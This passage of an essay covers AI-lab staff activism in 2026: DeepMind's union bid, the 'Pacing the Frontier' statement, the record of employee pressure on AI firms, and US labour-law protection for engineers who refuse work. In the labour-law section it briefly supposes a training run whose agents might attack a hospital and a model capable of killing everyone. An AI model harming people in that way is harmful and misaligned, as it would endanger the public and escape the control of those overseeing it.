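Some DeepMind staff in London concluded that letters were not enough. One told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each and answered questions at staff meetings with prepared statements. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognise them on behalf of about 1,000 employees.

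The organisers want Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries and to restore its weapons pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. Some have discussed a "research strike", in which they would keep working but do nothing likely to improve Gemini significantly.

The right to refuse could matter most to an engineer worried about safety. In the example of the twenty specialists, if each could refuse without risking her job, she would not need to be as sure that the others would refuse too. But the lab could still move more compliant staff onto the run, so delaying it would take as many refusals as before.

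The unions reported that 98% of CWU members at DeepMind backed the bid. Google's spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise. Fortune noted that the wider staff had not been polled, so the 98% figure is very little evidence of what other employees wanted.

Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google declined voluntary recognition on 20 May but agreed to mediated talks. The talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot. The CWU's John Chadfield accused management of treating the talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who did not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

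By 1 December the organisers were preparing for a vote that they could win with a simple majority of those voting. A secret ballot could measure opinion better than a letter, because staff can take part without risk. It could also show that most staff do not want a union. In November 2026, 75.3% of UK staff at the video game company Rockstar voted against recognising one, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Rockstar's union campaigned mostly on issues such as pay and overtime, so the vote is weak evidence of how DeepMind's staff feel about weapons, but it shows that skilled technical workers can reject a union by a wide margin.

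Winning the vote would not oblige Google to negotiate over military contracts or a right to refuse, as the organisers want. DeepMind argues that the unions could negotiate only over matters such as pay, hours and holiday, and British law does limit compulsory bargaining to roughly those subjects. A recognised union would still give staff an organisation that could reach everyone and call a strike ballot. Unions are also getting easier access to Google's staff. In November Prospect, another British union, announced an agreement that lets it speak to Google employees across the UK, according to Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*.

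The same workforce won a smaller concession more quickly. In October 2026 two former researchers revealed that DeepMind's UK contracts imposed a lifetime ban on criticising the company. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion, some posting an emoji that read "1984". On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left, and by 3 November the company had dropped the lifetime restriction for new recruits, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reported. Existing contracts did not change, although Steinhorn wrote a month later that the company was considering amending them too.

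### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Thirteen people had signed the Right to Warn letter two years earlier.

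*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list made that day, with 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Fortune (2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day, and Wang later put it at 1,386. According to thezvi, she guessed that this was 8–10% of everyone who worked at a frontier lab. That would be about two people in a team of twenty, although signers were probably more common in some teams than others. Anonymous signatures add to the total, but an engineer can't tell from them whether a particular colleague agrees with her.

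The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI also supported the effort as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to help develop the means to do so.

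"Pacing the Frontier" falls well short of professional self-regulation. The signers did not promise to refuse anything, and instead of proposing a rule for engineers, they asked a government to act. Because chief executives signed alongside their staff, it looks more like an industry asking for regulation that would bind all its members equally.

The statement may still be sincere, since executives who fear a race may want someone to stop all of them at once. But an employee risks very little by signing a letter that the chief executive has signed, so a thousand names on it are weaker evidence of what the staff would do in a dispute than a hundred names on a letter the company opposed.

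The statement could still help engineers. An engineer who argues for slowing down can now quote her own company's leaders, and she knows that over a thousand people in the industry share at least some of her concern. To turn the statement into a professional commitment, the signers would have to say what they would decline to build until the tools existed. Such a pledge would also show which executives were still willing to sign. If it covered several labs, it would need legal advice, because antitrust law can restrict some agreements between competing companies or their staff.

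### How strong the record is

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in autumn 2026 that journalists, experts, campaigners and staff had an "actually pretty remarkable" record of holding AI companies to account, given the modest effort involved. He attributed their success to the many people in the companies who want to do the right thing, and to the companies' fear that staff who come to see them as "the bad guys" will leave.

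One of Wiblin's cases was a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. By his account, the bill would have made it very hard for any government to halt a dangerous training run and would have overridden several state laws. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws. Amodei attributed the problem partly to communication. Wiblin thought the concession still left states unable to stop training, and he urged Anthropic's employees to keep pressing.

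His claim holds up well when a company has little to lose by conceding. Google could drop a lifetime ban on criticism without losing a customer, and it lost little by giving up Maven in 2018. Staff did much worse when a company stood to lose a valuable contract that its rivals would gladly take, as with Nimbus and the 2026 Pentagon deals. The exception is OpenAI in 2023, where employees won a very large concession, but they had nearly everyone on their side and a rich company ready to hire them all.

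The record also looks better than it should because failed petitions get less attention than successful ones. Outsiders can't easily separate the effects of staff pressure and bad publicity, since the two usually occur together. Wiblin could fairly reply that he was comparing results with effort, and that signing a letter takes a few minutes. Even a small chance of changing a company's policy might justify that effort.

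None of these cases involved engineers jointly refusing to carry out a training run on safety grounds. The closest is that of the nine engineers who refused to build the air gap, but their objection concerned how Google's technology would be used. Google later developed an air-gapped cloud anyway and sold it to governments. It is therefore unknown whether a lab would give way if five of its twenty specialists refused such a run, or how long it would take to replace them.

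### What American labour law protects

In the United States, section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the act. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied this right to seven men who had walked out of a freezing machine shop in Baltimore, and their employer had to take them back.

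Those men were protesting about their own working conditions. Workers are in a much weaker position when they protest about danger to someone else, as two nurses at a New York nursing home discovered. The home had no air conditioning during a July heat wave, and four residents went to hospital with dehydration. The nurses called a state hotline to report the conditions, according to Boggs, in *Orchard Park Health Care Center*. The home discharged one nurse and suspended the other, who never returned. A state inspector found no violations.

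An administrative judge ruled for the nurses. He reasoned that a workplace notice of the staff's legal duty to report neglect made such reports part of their working conditions. In NLRB's *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the Board agreed that the nurses had acted together but overturned his conclusion. The encyclopedia article *Protected concerted activity* explains that their complaint concerned the patients' conditions and was not for the mutual aid of employees. The staff had no bottled water either, so the nurses might well have won if they had complained about working in the heat themselves.

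This rule gives engineers in a lab the least protection when they are acting most like professionals. The law probably allows the company to dismiss five engineers who refuse to continue a training run because its agents might attack a hospital, but probably protects them if they refuse because the lab expects them to watch alerts all night after a full day's work. Engineers could honestly raise both safety and working conditions, since tired staff are bad at monitoring. They might also argue that a model capable of killing everyone would kill the employees too, but the Board seems very unlikely to treat that as a dispute about working conditions.

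Section 7 can protect some activity that reaches beyond the workplace. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that it can cover political advocacy related to employees' interests as employees. In 2023, the Board ruled that it can also protect staff who support people who are not legally employees, such as contractors and interns (Shepherd, *Group Activity to Aid Nonemployees Can Be Protected*, 2023). That ruling might help engineers who speak up for contract workers who label training data, but it may not protect those who speak up for members of the public with no connection to the workplace.

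Lawyers at the Board recently concluded that a major technology company had lawfully dismissed employees who organised a similar protest, a 2024 walkout in support of a political campaign, according to McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*. Their memo is not a Board ruling, and a McCarter lawyer noted that a different Board might decide otherwise. The Nimbus protesters also filed a complaint, but no outcome has been reported. The act excludes supervisors from its protections, so a senior engineer who manages a team may be taking a greater legal risk than the people who report to her.

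Some labour lawyers think the law should do more to protect workers who object to their employer's business on moral grounds. OnLabor's *Organizing for Morality in High Tech Part Two* argues that if workers consider the morality of the business central to their jobs, that should be enough to protect a strike or require the employer to bargain. The company could still defend its decision in those negotiations. OnLabor's *Organizing for Morality in High Tech Part Three* adds that changing jobs may not help a worker whose objection applies to most of the industry. Employers would answer that a business cannot run if every choice of customer becomes a labour dispute. But Crain's *Profit, Mission, and Protest at Work* (2024) describes how firms have come to use a social purpose to attract workers. AI labs do this more than most. An engineer who took a job partly because the lab promised to put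 safety first has some reason to call that promise one of her working conditions.

Until the law changes, safety staff at a Californian lab would probably be better protected if they signed a joint report to the state's attorney general than if they stopped work. Each could claim protection under SB 53 if she reasonably believed the danger met the act's threshold, whether or not federal labour law protected the group. They would be protected for making the report, but the company could still order them to continue the run while the attorney general read it.
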